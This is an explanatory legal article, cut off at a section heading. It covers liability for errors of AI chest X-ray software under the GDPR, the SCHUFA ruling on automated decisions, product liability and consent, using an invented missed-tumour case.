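# Liability for errors of AI in healthcare under the GDPR and European law, and the right to explanation of automated decisions

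## What can go wrong with AI in medical care, and which European laws respond?

Liability for errors of AI in healthcare concerns who must answer to a patient when medical software gets something wrong. Clinical AI uses machine learning to support or make decisions about diagnosis, triage (sorting patients by urgency) or treatment. Several bodies of European law apply to its errors. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) gives people rights over their personal data and over decisions computers make about them. Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective goods, and the new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), expressly extends it to software. National medical liability law covers carelessness by doctors and hospitals. Legal scholars have long disputed whether the GDPR also contains a "right to explanation",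 a right to learn how a computer reached its decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on that question in 2025.

### One missed tumour, three ways of using the software

In an invented case, a patient with a persistent cough has a chest X-ray at a hospital in an EU country. The X-ray shows an early lung tumour, but the hospital's software, which runs on the supplier's servers, marks the image as normal. Doctors find the cancer only 14 months later. The legal position depends heavily on what the hospital used the software for, so the case has three versions.

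- Version A: a radiologist reads the film with the software's mark in view and also reports it as normal.
- Version B: the software clears the film and no human reads it.
- Version C: the software only sets the order of reading. It places the film low in the queue, films with a warning keep going ahead of it, and a radiologist reaches it far too late.

Version A closely resembles cases in English hospitals. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, analysed 93,326 chest X-rays from five hospital trusts. The human readers who reported on the X-rays could always see the marks made by a program called qXR. Doctors later diagnosed 558 cancers. The program had classified the X-ray as normal in 55 of these cases, and the human reader had done so in 86. In 33 cases both had found nothing abnormal, and those patients waited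 a median of 177 days for their diagnosis, compared with 38 days where both had found something. The patient in version A would be among the 33, with one of the longer waits.

These figures are not a count of mistakes. The readers could see the program's marks, so the figures don't show how they would have done without them. A cancer found later may also have been invisible on the film. Among the cases where a reader had dismissed the program's finding and the patient proved to have cancer, Woznitza and colleagues knew of only a few in which a second look revealed a definite error. A court would also want to know whether the tumour was visible on the patient's film, so the invented case stipulates that it was.

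According to *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026), Oxipit obtained the first European certification for software that independently reports chest X-rays showing no abnormality. British radiation rules still forbid this practice because they require a human operator to sign the report. A certificate lets a manufacturer sell its product, but national law may still require a human to read the X-rays.

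The English trial tested the function at issue in version C, switching the reordering of the queue on and off by day. On days with reordering, the median wait for a report fell from 47 hours to about 34. The median time to a cancer diagnosis was 44 days against 46, a difference well within chance. So where hospitals read films within days, a film's place in the queue seldom makes much difference, though one badly delayed film may not show up in an average. Harm of the kind in version C requires a long backlog, and such backlogs exist. Nash and colleagues cite an estimate that 330,000 X-rays in the UK had waited more than 30 days for a report.

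### How often the software is wrong

Sensitivity is the share of abnormal films that a program marks as abnormal. Specificity is the share of normal films that it marks as normal. Kumar, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device*, counted both on 522 films:

| | Program marks "abnormal" | Program marks "normal" |
|---|---|---|
| 64 abnormal films | 62 | 2 |
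| 458 normal films | 112 | 346 |

Sensitivity here is 62 out of 64, or 97%, and specificity is 346 out of 458, or 76%. The patient with the missed tumour is in the top right-hand cell. Of the 348 films that the program cleared, two were abnormal, or one in 174. The trade-off for that low rate is 112 false alarms.

The balance between the two kinds of error is partly a choice, because the program gives each film a score and someone has to set the threshold above which a film counts as abnormal. A low threshold catches more tumours but raises more false alarms. Nash and colleagues note that, with thresholds suited to use without a human reader, studies report sensitivities above 99% but specificities of only 28% to 67%. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in one of the eleven studies they reviewed in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and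 prospects*. They calculate that a program in India raised only four false alarms in about a million films but missed 1,011 of the 3,033 abnormal ones.

Vasilev and colleagues report an overall sensitivity of 97.8% and consider such programs ready for clinical practice. That conclusion deserves some caution because they rated five of the eleven studies at high risk of bias, the strongest large result comes from their own earlier work, and the margin of error for specificity runs from 53.0% to 99.7%. A hospital cannot infer its own error rate from such an average.

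Accuracy in sorting normal from abnormal films also does not carry over to small tumours, which typically appear as nodules (small round spots). In *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs*, the software found 33.3% of lung nodules on emergency-department films, but nodules were so rare that the uncertainty range was about 10% to 65%. In the English trial, its sensitivity for nodules was 79%, measured on the harder films where the program and the report had disagreed about something.

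### Why it goes wrong

Even a well-made test will miss some cases. Other misses could have been prevented, and who could have prevented them depends on the cause.

The manufacturer chooses the training data. If the films used to train the program came mostly from one group of patients, it may do worse on others; Nash and colleagues mention studies that found lower sensitivity in ethnic minorities. The manufacturer may also have set the threshold, unless the hospital could adjust it and did.

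A program that works well when a hospital buys it can get worse later, which engineers call drift. For example, the hospital may replace a scanner or begin to serve an older population, so that new films no longer resemble those the program was trained on. Responsibility is harder to assign in these cases because the manufacturer knows the program, while the hospital knows about the scanner. Drift is also harder to notice in Version B, because there is no human report to compare with the software's. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists re-read a random sample of the films the software has cleared.

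Wrong input usually starts in the hospital, for example when an X-ray is badly exposed or filed under another patient's name. Missing input causes similar harm. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal, but a program that receives only the image cannot take that history into account.

Misuse means using a product outside the purpose for which the manufacturer offers it. The program in the English trial is a support tool for health professionals, so a hospital that let it clear films on its own would be misusing it.

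The person reading the film may also follow a wrong mark from the software against the evidence of the film (automation bias) or dismiss a correct one. *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation* summarises a study by Bernstein and colleagues, which found that radiologists raised more false alarms when the software gave them wrong results. In the English trial, some readers may have dismissed correct marks. In 53 of its cancer cases, the program had marked the film as abnormal and the reader reported it as normal, though the program's finding was not always one that suggests cancer.

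The patient cannot see any of this. A badly set threshold and a careless reader both result in a report marked "normal". Before suing anyone, the patient therefore needs records of the software's output, the version and threshold in use, and who opened the film and when.

### The legal terms

The EU laws on these matters are either regulations or directives. A regulation, such as the GDPR, is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States" (European Union, 2016). A directive sets a result that each state must write into its own law by a deadline. The deadline for the Product Liability Directive is 9 December 2026 (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*). Germany will replace its Product Liability Act on that day, according to Pinsent Masons' *How new EU product liability rules will impact the healthcare sector*. A patient who sues a manufacturer therefore does so under national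 law, such as Germany's or Poland's, but no member state may make its rules stricter or milder than the directive unless the directive permits it.

Patients bring their claims in national courts. When the meaning of EU law is in doubt, the national court can refer the question to the Court of Justice, and a court of last instance generally must. The Court of Justice's interpretation binds courts throughout the Union, and the national court then decides the case.

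Article 4 of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, called the data subject. Data concerning health are personal data that reveal something about that person's state of health. The patient's film meets both definitions, and so does the software's mark on it, even if the mark is false. The GDPR forbids processing health data unless an exception applies, and one of the exceptions is for medical diagnosis.

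The controller is whoever decides why and how to process the data, here the hospital. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf. In the English trial, the hospitals replaced the patients' identities with codes, sent the films to the supplier's cloud and got marked films back. An EU supplier in that position would normally be a processor and have to follow the hospital's documented instructions. If it decided on its own to train its next product on the films, Article 28 would make it a controller for that use, with a controller's duties.

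Medical cases usually depend on fault liability, which requires the patient to show that the doctor or hospital failed to take the care they owed. The Product Liability Directive instead imposes strict liability, so a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it was careful, subject to a few defences. The EU has no separate liability law for AI, and in October 2026 its lawmakers split over whether to bring back such rules, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

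Safety law applies before any harm occurs. The Medical Device Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, requires most diagnostic software to pass certification before sale, and the CE mark shows that a product has done so. Devices fall into classes from I to III by rising risk, and an independent body examines the manufacturer's evidence for software in class IIa or above. The program in the English trial and Oxipit's program both belong to class IIb, although the first assists a reader and the second works without one. The manufacturer's stated purpose is therefore a much better guide than the class to how a hospital may use a product. Certified software can still be defective. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, adds duties of safety and human oversight and a narrow right to an explanation, but no claim to compensation.

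### The routes open to the patient

The patient may take several routes at once, since the Product Liability Directive leaves GDPR claims and other national claims intact. Some routes fit some of the three versions better than others. Article 22 of the GDPR, on decisions "based solely on automated processing", matters most in version B. Meszaros, Minari and Huys (2022), in *The future regulation of artificial intelligence systems in healthcare services*, describe a similar system that decides alone whether a COVID-19 patient can leave hospital. A claim for careless reading suits version A, where there is a reader to blame. In version B, the patient would have to argue that the hospital should never have let the software work alone, or that it failed to check on the software.

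The new product liability rules cover only software that reaches the market or enters service after 8 December 2026, a date set by a May 2026 correction to the directive. A patient's claim against the manufacturer of older software falls under the previous directive, from 1985. Patients' options under data protection law may also change, as the European Commission proposed amendments on 19 November 2025 and negotiations continue. Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2025) marks the proposed amendments in the text of the regulation.

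| Route | Against whom | What the patient must show | What it yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data (Article 15 GDPR) | The hospital, as controller | Identity, if the hospital has reasonable doubts; to learn about the logic involved, normally also an automated decision under Article 22 | A copy of the patient's data, as a rule within a month; for automated decisions, "meaningful information about the logic involved" |
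| Challenge to an automated decision (Article 22 GDPR) | The hospital | A decision without meaningful human involvement and with legal or similarly significant effects | Protection from such a decision or, where the law permits it, safeguards such as human review; no money |
| Complaint or court action (Articles 77 and 79 GDPR) | The hospital or the software supplier | For a complaint, reasons to think that the use of the patient's data infringes the GDPR; for a court order, an infringement of the patient's rights | Orders to comply; from the data protection authority possibly a fine, which does not go to the patient |
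| Damages under data protection law (Article 82 GDPR) | The hospital; the supplier if it broke a processor's duties or the hospital's lawful instructions | An infringement of the GDPR (a wrong diagnosis is not automatically one), damage and a causal link | Compensation for material and non-material damage, unless the defendant proves that it is in no way responsible |
| Product liability (Directive 2024/2853) | The manufacturer; if it is outside the EU, also the importer or authorised representative | A defect, damage and a causal link, with presumptions that can help the patient; no carelessness | Compensation for death, physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm, and for the losses that follow |
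| National medical liability | The doctor, the hospital or both, depending on the country | Usually care below the required standard, damage and a causal link | Compensation under national rules |

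## When does a diagnosis or triage made with AI count as an automated decision?

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing, including profiling", if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them "similarly significantly". The GDPR defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their health. If the article covers the patient with the missed tumour, the hospital needed a special legal ground for letting the software decide. It also owed the patient safeguards such as human review, and meaningful information about the logic involved. Otherwise, only the GDPR's ordinary rules apply.

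### The three conditions

The leading case, the Court of Justice's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerns a credit score and is usually called SCHUFA after the company involved. The Court held that Article 22(1) applies only when three conditions are all met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects.

The GDPR does not define "decision". Recital 71 in its preamble says that a decision "may include a measure", and gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. A diagnosis can be hard to separate from the decision that follows it. A "normal" chest X-ray report, for example, usually ends the search for a cause. But a hospital could argue that a diagnosis is only a finding about the body and that the decision is what someone then does about it, and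 a finding nobody acts on is hardly a decision. The EU data protection authorities' guidelines on Article 22, issued in 2017 and later revised, give the example of a local surgery whose computer puts a patient in the group most likely to get heart disease, and treat this as a profile. If the computer then invited only that group for a check-up, it would also be deciding who gets one.

According to the guidelines, "solely" means that no human takes part in the decision process. The engineers who trained the program and the manager who set its threshold don't count as taking part, because they didn't consider the individual patient.

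A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights or legal status, for example by denying a social benefit that the law grants. Misreading an X-ray doesn't change anyone's rights, so a clinical case normally depends on whether the decision "similarly significantly affects" the patient. Under the guidelines, the relevant decisions are those that could significantly affect a person's circumstances or choices, have a prolonged or permanent impact, or exclude or discriminate against people. The guidelines list decisions on access to health services as likely examples. If an X-ray that shows a tumour is cleared, and the patient misses a CT scan and 14 months of treatment as a result, the decision meets all of these descriptions except perhaps discrimination.

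The guidelines' word "potential" suggests that the better test is what a decision of this kind can do to a patient. The article can therefore apply even when the software correctly clears a healthy patient's film and the patient gets the same report a radiologist would have written. If it applied only to wrong results, a hospital could never know beforehand whether it had to comply.

### A prohibition or a right to object

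The word "right" in Article 22 suggests that the protection applies only when the patient invokes it. The legal scholar Luca Tosoni defended that reading in 2021. The structure of the GDPR gives it some support, because Article 22 is in the same chapter as the rights of access, erasure and objection, which people exercise by making a request. On this view, a hospital could let software clear X-rays on its own until a patient objected.

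The data protection authorities argued instead that Article 22(1) is a general prohibition, which protects people even if they take no action. Recital 71 says that such decisions "should be allowed" in certain cases, which implies that they are otherwise forbidden. The exception for explicit consent also supports this reading, since there would be little reason to ask for consent to a decision that was lawful until the patient objected.

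The Court of Justice agreed with the authorities, holding that Article 22(1) lays down "a prohibition in principle" that applies without a person having to invoke it individually. This matters in hospitals because patients seldom know which program has processed their images and so could not object to it.

In November 2025 the European Commission reopened the issue by proposing to recast Article 22 as a set of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, gave a joint opinion in February 2026. In their press release, they asked for the changes to be clarified (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). They also wanted to keep the prohibition in principle, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *EDPB and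 EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*.

The member states seem to agree that Article 22 should keep its present structure. The digital rights network EDRi, in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), welcomed the apparent removal of the proposed change to that structure from an early compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate. A later draft dated 22 June, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), again describes Article 22 as a right not to be subject to automated decisions, with exceptions. The Council settled its position in October, but the European Parliament had not yet agreed on its own by 22 October, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Until both adopt a new text, the present article applies as the Court of Justice has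 interpreted it.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a private German company that informs its business customers about people's creditworthiness. It assigns a person to a group with similar characteristics and predicts from that group's past behaviour how likely the person is to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the proceedings as OQ after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to delete some entries she said were incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method. It refused to reveal which factors it had used and how it weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

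OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, and OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court was worried about a gap in the law. If only the lender took a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know it. The court therefore asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was already an automated decision.

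On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice held that a credit score could be an automated decision. It read the concept of a decision as broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay. The score met the second condition, that it rest solely on automated processing, because SCHUFA's activity was profiling, which nobody disputed. On the third condition, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding of fact that a low score led a bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". They concluded that a score with such a determining role affects the person at least significantly.

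The Court then checked this result against the purpose of the GDPR. The case involved the applicant, the agency and the bank. If the Court had treated the score as only a preparatory step for the bank's decision, the agency would have escaped the special rules even though its score largely determined the outcome, leaving the gap that worried the Wiesbaden court. The Court therefore held that the automated production of a score is itself an automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person concerned. It is then unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies.

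The bank relied "strongly" on the score, and the Court used this to show that the score had significant effects. The process was solely automated for a separate reason, which was that SCHUFA's computers had produced the score without human help. A bank employee's review of the application therefore made no difference. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* also concludes that human involvement at the banks did not matter, because they followed the scores for almost all credit decisions. The Court gave no figure, so it remains unclear how much less reliance would still be "strong".

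### From credit scores to medical risk scores

Little in this reasoning applies only to credit. The holding mentions contracts because the Wiesbaden court's question did, but Article 22 is not limited to contracts. On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner issued an opinion on its effect on AI. According to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, the commissioner pointed out that AI systems, like credit agencies, often prepare decisions that others make.

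The SCHUFA judgment applies most easily to healthcare when three separate parties are again involved. Suppose an outside company, acting as a controller in its own right, analyses scans and sends a cancer risk score to a family doctor, much as SCHUFA sent a credit score to a bank. The doctor refers patients with high scores to a specialist and sends the others home. The doctor cannot explain the score, and the company could say that it only supplied information.

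The Court of Justice's judgment probably applies to most hospitals too, although their situation is different. The hospital in the invented case chose the software, runs it on its own patients and treats them, while the supplier is normally only a processor. A patient who wants information can ask the hospital, and Article 28 requires the hospital's contract with the supplier to oblige the supplier to help answer such requests. The gap that concerned the Court is therefore much smaller, and a hospital could argue that the judgment does not apply to it. But the Court first reached its result from the wording of Article 22(1), and only afterwards found it confirmed by the danger of a gap. It would also be odd if a hospital could avoid the article by running the software itself when an outside company doing the same work could not. A national court could still decide otherwise, because the Court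 tied its warning about circumvention to cases with three parties.

A more serious argument against applying the ruling to medicine is that a doctor has a duty to examine the evidence and reach a conclusion that meets professional standards. A loan officer owes an applicant no comparable duty, and a bank may adopt a rule of refusing everyone below a certain score. On this argument, the law itself requires a human to make an independent assessment before a score affects a patient's care.

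The weakness of this argument is that the Court of Justice relied on what banks actually did, and a duty to think independently does not prove that doctors do so. If the duty alone were enough to avoid Article 22, no hospital that employs doctors could ever come under it for its diagnoses, however mechanically those doctors worked.

But it is harder to judge how much staff rely on a program in practice in a hospital than in a bank. Most routine chest X-rays show nothing serious, so an accurate program and a careful radiologist will agree on most films even if the radiologist ignores the program. Agreement "in almost all cases" therefore shows very little about reliance in radiology, though it would show strong reliance in a bank that refuses low scorers. A court would learn more from how the radiologist read the films that the program got wrong.

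In the English trial described earlier, human readers found something abnormal on 22 (40%) of the 55 cancer patients' films that the program had classified as normal, so its classification did not settle the matter in those cases. The readers also often judged films normal that the program had classified as abnormal. Disagreement does not prove good judgment, however, and the figures cover only cancer patients at hospitals taking part in a study. Results might be quite different at a hospital with fewer radiologists and a longer queue.

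### What makes human review meaningful

If the judgment on credit scores does not carry over, a hospital can still come under Article 22 if its own doctors contribute nothing to the result. Under the data protection authorities' guidelines, a controller is still taking solely automated decisions when it has someone routinely apply automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result. Human review must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

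A radiologist has authority if they can sign a report that contradicts the software without first asking a manager. An administrator who only checks that the right name is on the film lacks the necessary competence. The relevant data include the image and the reason for the referral, such as a persistent cough in a lifelong smoker, so a radiologist who reads only the software's summary has not considered them. The guidelines set no minimum time, but if the rota allows only a few seconds per film, the radiologist's formal competence and authority will do little to show that the review was meaningful.

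The review also has to happen before the decision takes effect and concern the particular patient. Nash and colleagues recommend re-reading a random sample of cleared films. This is a good way to discover errors and drift, but the films of patients outside the sample still go unread.

A radiologist may study the film properly but still be swayed by the software's mark and overlook the tumour. The decision is still not solely automated under Article 22, because the radiologist took a real part in it. Medical liability law determines whether the radiologist was careless. It is less clear whether Article 22 applies when the software influences radiologists so strongly that they almost never disagree with it. Neither the guidelines nor the Court of Justice has settled how strong that influence must be for the decision to count as automated.

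The GDPR requires controllers to be able to demonstrate compliance, so the hospital must be able to show that its human review is meaningful. The guidelines advise controllers to record in their data protection impact assessment how far humans are involved and at what stage. This assessment is a written analysis of risks that the GDPR requires before high-risk processing. The hospital can then check practice against the plan using computer logs of who opened each film, for how long, and how often readers departed from the software's result. If a department's readers accepted that result on every one of thousands of films, including those where it later proved wrong, the hospital will find it hard to defend their review as meaningful.

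Some critics found the guidelines too lenient from the start. The campaign group Privacy International (2017) supported the draft's rule that a controller cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", but it asked for a sharper distinction between two of the authorities' examples. In the first, a human decides on a loan using an automatically produced profile; in the second, an algorithm decides without meaningful human input. The authorities placed only the second under Article 22. The facts of SCHUFA were much closer to the first, yet the Court of Justice held that the score itself was an automated decision. A hospital that relies on the guidelines alone may therefore underestimate its exposure. It should ask both whether its doctors exercise judgment and whether the software's output largely determines what they do.

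### Does Article 22 have any practical effect?

Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply if any one of its three conditions is unmet, and the easiest way for a controller to avoid it is to place a human somewhere in the process. Hospitals hardly need to arrange this, because almost every medical process already includes a doctor. Patients who don't know that software was involved also have difficulty showing that the doctor played no meaningful part in the decision.

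Legal scholars have severely criticised Article 22 for its lack of practical effectiveness, as the health lawyer Hannah van Kolfschooten (2024) notes in *A health-conformant reading*. Patients nonetheless have few alternatives, because neither the traditional list of patients' rights nor the AI Act contains a right not to be subject to automated medical decisions. Van Kolfschooten therefore examines whether Article 22 can give patients a right to refuse such decisions, and proposes a "health-conformant" reading that interprets the article for the medical setting and strengthens patients' rights.

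SCHUFA makes the proposal more plausible than it would have been a year earlier. The Court of Justice interpreted Article 22 in light of its purpose, which is to protect people from the particular risks of automated processing, and partly for that reason it read "decision" broadly. Without any change in the law, a court that took the same approach in a patient's case could treat a place in a triage queue as a decision, presume that decisions about care are significant, and require evidence that the doctor really exercised judgment.

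However, interpretation can extend Article 22(1) only so far, because the article still contains the word "solely". A patient whose film a radiologist reads attentively with the help of software is not subject to a solely automated decision, and it is hard to see how a court could derive from this article a right to have the film read without the software. A right to refuse also mainly helps patients who know that a program is involved. The automatic prohibition recognised in SCHUFA protects the others better, provided that an authority or a court enforces it.

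In a hospital with too few radiologists, a patient who opts out of the software might wait longer for a human. A health-conformant reading would have to take that delay into account, since delay can harm a patient's health, as automation can.

### The missed tumour and two real products

Version B, in which the software clears the X-ray and no human reads it or reviews the result, is the clearest case of an automated decision. The software's result ends the examination, and the patient loses the chance of early treatment. After SCHUFA, the hospital cannot easily argue that its report was only a preparatory step and that the doctor who ordered the X-ray made the real decision by not pursuing the matter. That doctor received a report marked "normal", probably had no way of checking it, and would almost always follow such reports.

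Oxipit's certified program works as version B describes. It reports films on its own when it finds no abnormality and leaves the rest to radiologists, so Article 22 would apply to only some of a hospital's patients. The number depends on the program's specificity. Suppose 700 of 1,000 films are normal. At the error rates that Nash and colleagues give for use without a reader (sensitivity above 99%, specificity of 28% to 67%), software would clear between 196 and 469 of the normal films and fewer than three of the 300 abnormal ones. Some 200 to 470 patients would therefore receive a solely automated decision, and nearly all of these decisions would be correct.

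To do this, a hospital needs both a certified product and a ground on which the GDPR permits the decision. Oxipit's European certificate covers only the product's safety and performance for its stated purpose, while Article 22 governs what a controller does to a particular person.

Version A, where a radiologist reads the film with the software's mark in view, normally falls outside Article 22. qXR, the program in the English trial, is this kind of support tool. The readers often disagreed with it, which suggests that they judged the images themselves. The patient in version A would need evidence that the radiologist at this hospital did not, for instance that they signed the report without opening the image. Showing only that the software and the radiologist made the same mistake would not be enough.

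The product's label does not protect the hospital either. If the hospital used qXR to clear X-rays that nobody read, it would be making solely automated decisions, and would also face questions about misusing a program meant for assistance.

Version C is the hardest to classify because it involves two decisions. The software's ranking determines how long the patient waits, and a radiologist later decides what the film shows. If no one checks the queue or can move a film up in it, the ranking is solely automated even though a radiologist eventually reads the film, because that reading can't undo the delay.

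Whether the ranking has a significant effect depends on the length of the queue. In the English trial, where films typically waited no more than two days, reordering made no clear difference to the time until a cancer diagnosis. A low place in such a queue is hardly comparable to the refusal of a loan. Where films wait for months, the same program's ranking can determine whether a tumour is found in time, and then Article 22 very probably applies. A hospital that introduces reordering while its waits are short should therefore reassess it if a backlog builds up. It can also reduce the legal and medical risks by having staff who can see the referral notes review the bottom of the queue every day and move urgent patients up.

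## When may a hospital let software decide alone?

When software clears the patient's X-ray and no human reads it (version B), the hospital makes a solely automated decision. Article 22 of the GDPR forbids this unless the hospital passes two tests. The first, in Article 22(2), requires one of three grounds: a contract with the patient, a law that authorises the decision, or the patient's explicit consent. The second, in Article 22(4), applies to decisions based on sensitive data, including health data: the patient must have explicitly consented to the use of the data, or a law must allow it for reasons of substantial public interest. Either way, the hospital must have suitable safeguards in place.

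| Ground in Article 22(2) | What it requires | What the hospital still needs for health data |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The hospital needs the automated decision to conclude or perform a contract with the patient | Explicit consent or a law of substantial public interest, since a contract does not count here |
| Law | EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down safeguards | Proof that the law serves a substantial public interest and is proportionate, or else explicit consent |
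| Explicit consent | The patient expressly agrees to the automated decision | Express agreement to the use of health data for that purpose |

### Contract and law

Whether patients have a contract with their hospital varies by country. German patients normally do, because the civil code treats medical treatment as a contract, while patients of a tax-funded public service often don't. Even with a contract, the hospital must show that the automated decision is necessary to carry it out. Necessity is interpreted strictly in the data protection authorities' guidelines, so a hospital cannot rely on the contract if an effective and less intrusive method exists. Radiologists have read chest X-rays for more than a century, which makes necessity hard to argue in a well-staffed hospital. A hospital with thousands of unread films has a better case, since under the guidelines the volume of work can make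 routine human involvement impractical. But proving necessity would gain the hospital little, because a contract does not satisfy Article 22(4).

The second ground requires more than a general legal duty to run a hospital. Recital 71 refers to decisions "expressly authorised" by law, and that law must itself include measures to protect people. Oxipit's European certificate does not meet this requirement because it concerns only the product.

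Section 37 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act is an example of a sufficient law. It lets insurers decide some claims by computer, even using health data, for instance by applying a binding scale of fees to a doctor's bill. If the insurer doesn't pay in full, the insured person can demand human review. The section covers payment for treatment, not diagnosis.

A parliament could pass a similar law for chest X-rays. The law would have to serve a substantial public interest, such as clearing a backlog of unread films that leaves tumours undetected, and the parliament would have to show that letting software work alone is proportionate. Opponents could point out that hospitals can also shorten a backlog by sending films to outside radiologists, so that a human still reads every one. Italy's Law 132 of 2025, by contrast, treats AI in healthcare as a support and always leaves the decision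 to medical professionals, so an Italian hospital could hardly defend version B even if the patient had agreed to it.

### Why the usual ground for medical data is not enough

Hospitals seldom ask patients for consent to process their data, and usually they don't have to. Article 9(2)(h) allows them to use health data when necessary for medical diagnosis or care, provided that someone bound by professional secrecy is responsible. That covers version A, including the software that assists the radiologist. A hospital might well assume that it also covers version B, since the purpose is the same.

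The legislators picked only two of the ten exceptions in Article 9(2) for Article 22(4): explicit consent (point (a)) and substantial public interest (point (g)). If a court added medical diagnosis, the restriction would have almost no effect in healthcare, where nearly every automated decision serves diagnosis or care.

The GDPR's rules can be awkward for hospitals. A bank may let software refuse a loan if its contract with the customer makes this necessary, but a hospital may not let software clear an X-ray on that ground alone, even if the software makes fewer mistakes than staff. Article 22(4) also leaves out Article 9(2)(c), the vital-interests exception that lets doctors use an unconscious patient's data. An emergency department that let software alone rank unconscious patients would therefore need a specific law, because those patients cannot consent. It would be much simpler to have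 a nurse check the ranking and change it where necessary.

### Three fines in Italy

On 15 December 2022, the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, fined three healthcare providers in Friuli Venezia Giulia €55,000 each. According to Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, the providers had used algorithms and patients' data to profile each patient's risk of complications from Covid-19, so that they could identify a suitable diagnosis and treatment in good time. MLex's *Three Italian healthcare providers receive GDPR fines* (2023) summarises the authority's objection as a lack of sufficient legal basis and consent.

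The database lists four GDPR provisions for each fine. Article 5(1)(a) requires lawful, fair and transparent processing, and Article 9 restricts the use of sensitive data. Article 14 requires controllers to tell people about data obtained from other sources, and Article 35 requires an impact assessment. The Garante also relied on Article 2-sexies of Italy's privacy code, which sets out when controllers may process sensitive data in the substantial public interest.

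Article 22 is not on the list. The health bodies were at fault for creating the profiles, regardless of how doctors later used them. A hospital can therefore break the GDPR with a risk score even if a doctor makes every decision. Enforcement Tracker ranks each of these €55,000 fines in the top quarter of those it records for healthcare, although the sum is not large for a hospital.

The hospital in the invented case could fairly object that a chest X-ray ordered for a persistent cough is ordinary care, whereas the Italian bodies were predicting how people would fare if they caught an infection. That difference would help the hospital justify its use of the data under Article 9(2)(h), but Article 22(4) excludes that ground for any solely automated decision.

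### Consent to an X-ray and consent to the software

Unless a specific law allows it, a hospital needs the patient's explicit consent to use software as in version B. Patients also consent to medical procedures under national medical law, but that consent concerns what happens to their bodies. For a simple X-ray, a patient may give that consent just by stepping up to the machine. Explicit consent under the GDPR concerns the data and the automated decision. It requires an express statement, such as a signature, and the hospital must be able to prove that the patient gave it. A patient can therefore agree to the X-ray but refuse to let the software decide.

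Article 7 requires the hospital to present its request for consent separately from other matters, so a sentence buried in the admission form is not enough. The hospital should tell the patient that the software may clear the film, that no radiologist will read it in that case, and how to get a human reading instead. The form should also say roughly how often the software misses something, since few people could weigh the choice without that. One signature can satisfy both tests if the form names both the use of health data and the automated decision.

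Patients may withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal doesn't make an earlier decision unlawful. It is less clear what a hospital must do about an X-ray that the software has already cleared. If the patient in the invented case had withdrawn consent a month after the X-ray, the hospital would still have been relying on the software's "normal" result, and the cautious course would have been to have a radiologist read the image.

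### Can a sick patient refuse?

Consent must also be free, which under recital 42 requires that the person has a genuine choice and can refuse without detriment. Under recital 43, consent should not serve as a ground where there is a clear imbalance between the person and the controller, particularly if the controller is a public authority. Many hospitals are public bodies, and a patient with a persistent cough is in a weak position if the town has only one radiology department. The European Data Protection Board warned in a 2019 opinion on clinical trials that a participant's poor health can create such an imbalance.

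Illness alone does not seem to prevent a patient from validly consenting to an automated decision. Sick people consent to surgery, often with far more at stake. Article 22(4) also lists explicit consent as a ground for using health data, which would mean little in medicine if the sick could not give it. It seems more useful to ask what happens to patients who refuse than whether they are ill.

That patient must be able to get a human reading without a serious disadvantage. In the English trial the median wait for a report was about two days at most, so a patient who refused software in a similar hospital would lose very little. Where radiologists are months behind, the patient has to choose between a result today and one in three months, and many will consent to the software for that reason alone. The hospital decides how to use the working time that the software saves, so if it reserves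 none of it for patients who refuse, it is partly responsible for their delay, even if everybody waited that long before it bought the software.

The time required is probably modest. At the error rates given earlier for use without a reader, software would clear roughly 200 to 470 of 1,000 films, and radiologists would read the rest. If one patient in ten refused, radiologists would read only 20 to 47 more films.

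Some patients, including young children and people with severe dementia, cannot consent for themselves. Recital 71 states that solely automated decisions should not concern a child. National law may let a parent or guardian consent for these patients, but a hospital would be safer sending their films straight to a radiologist.

### Human review, the patient's view and the right to contest

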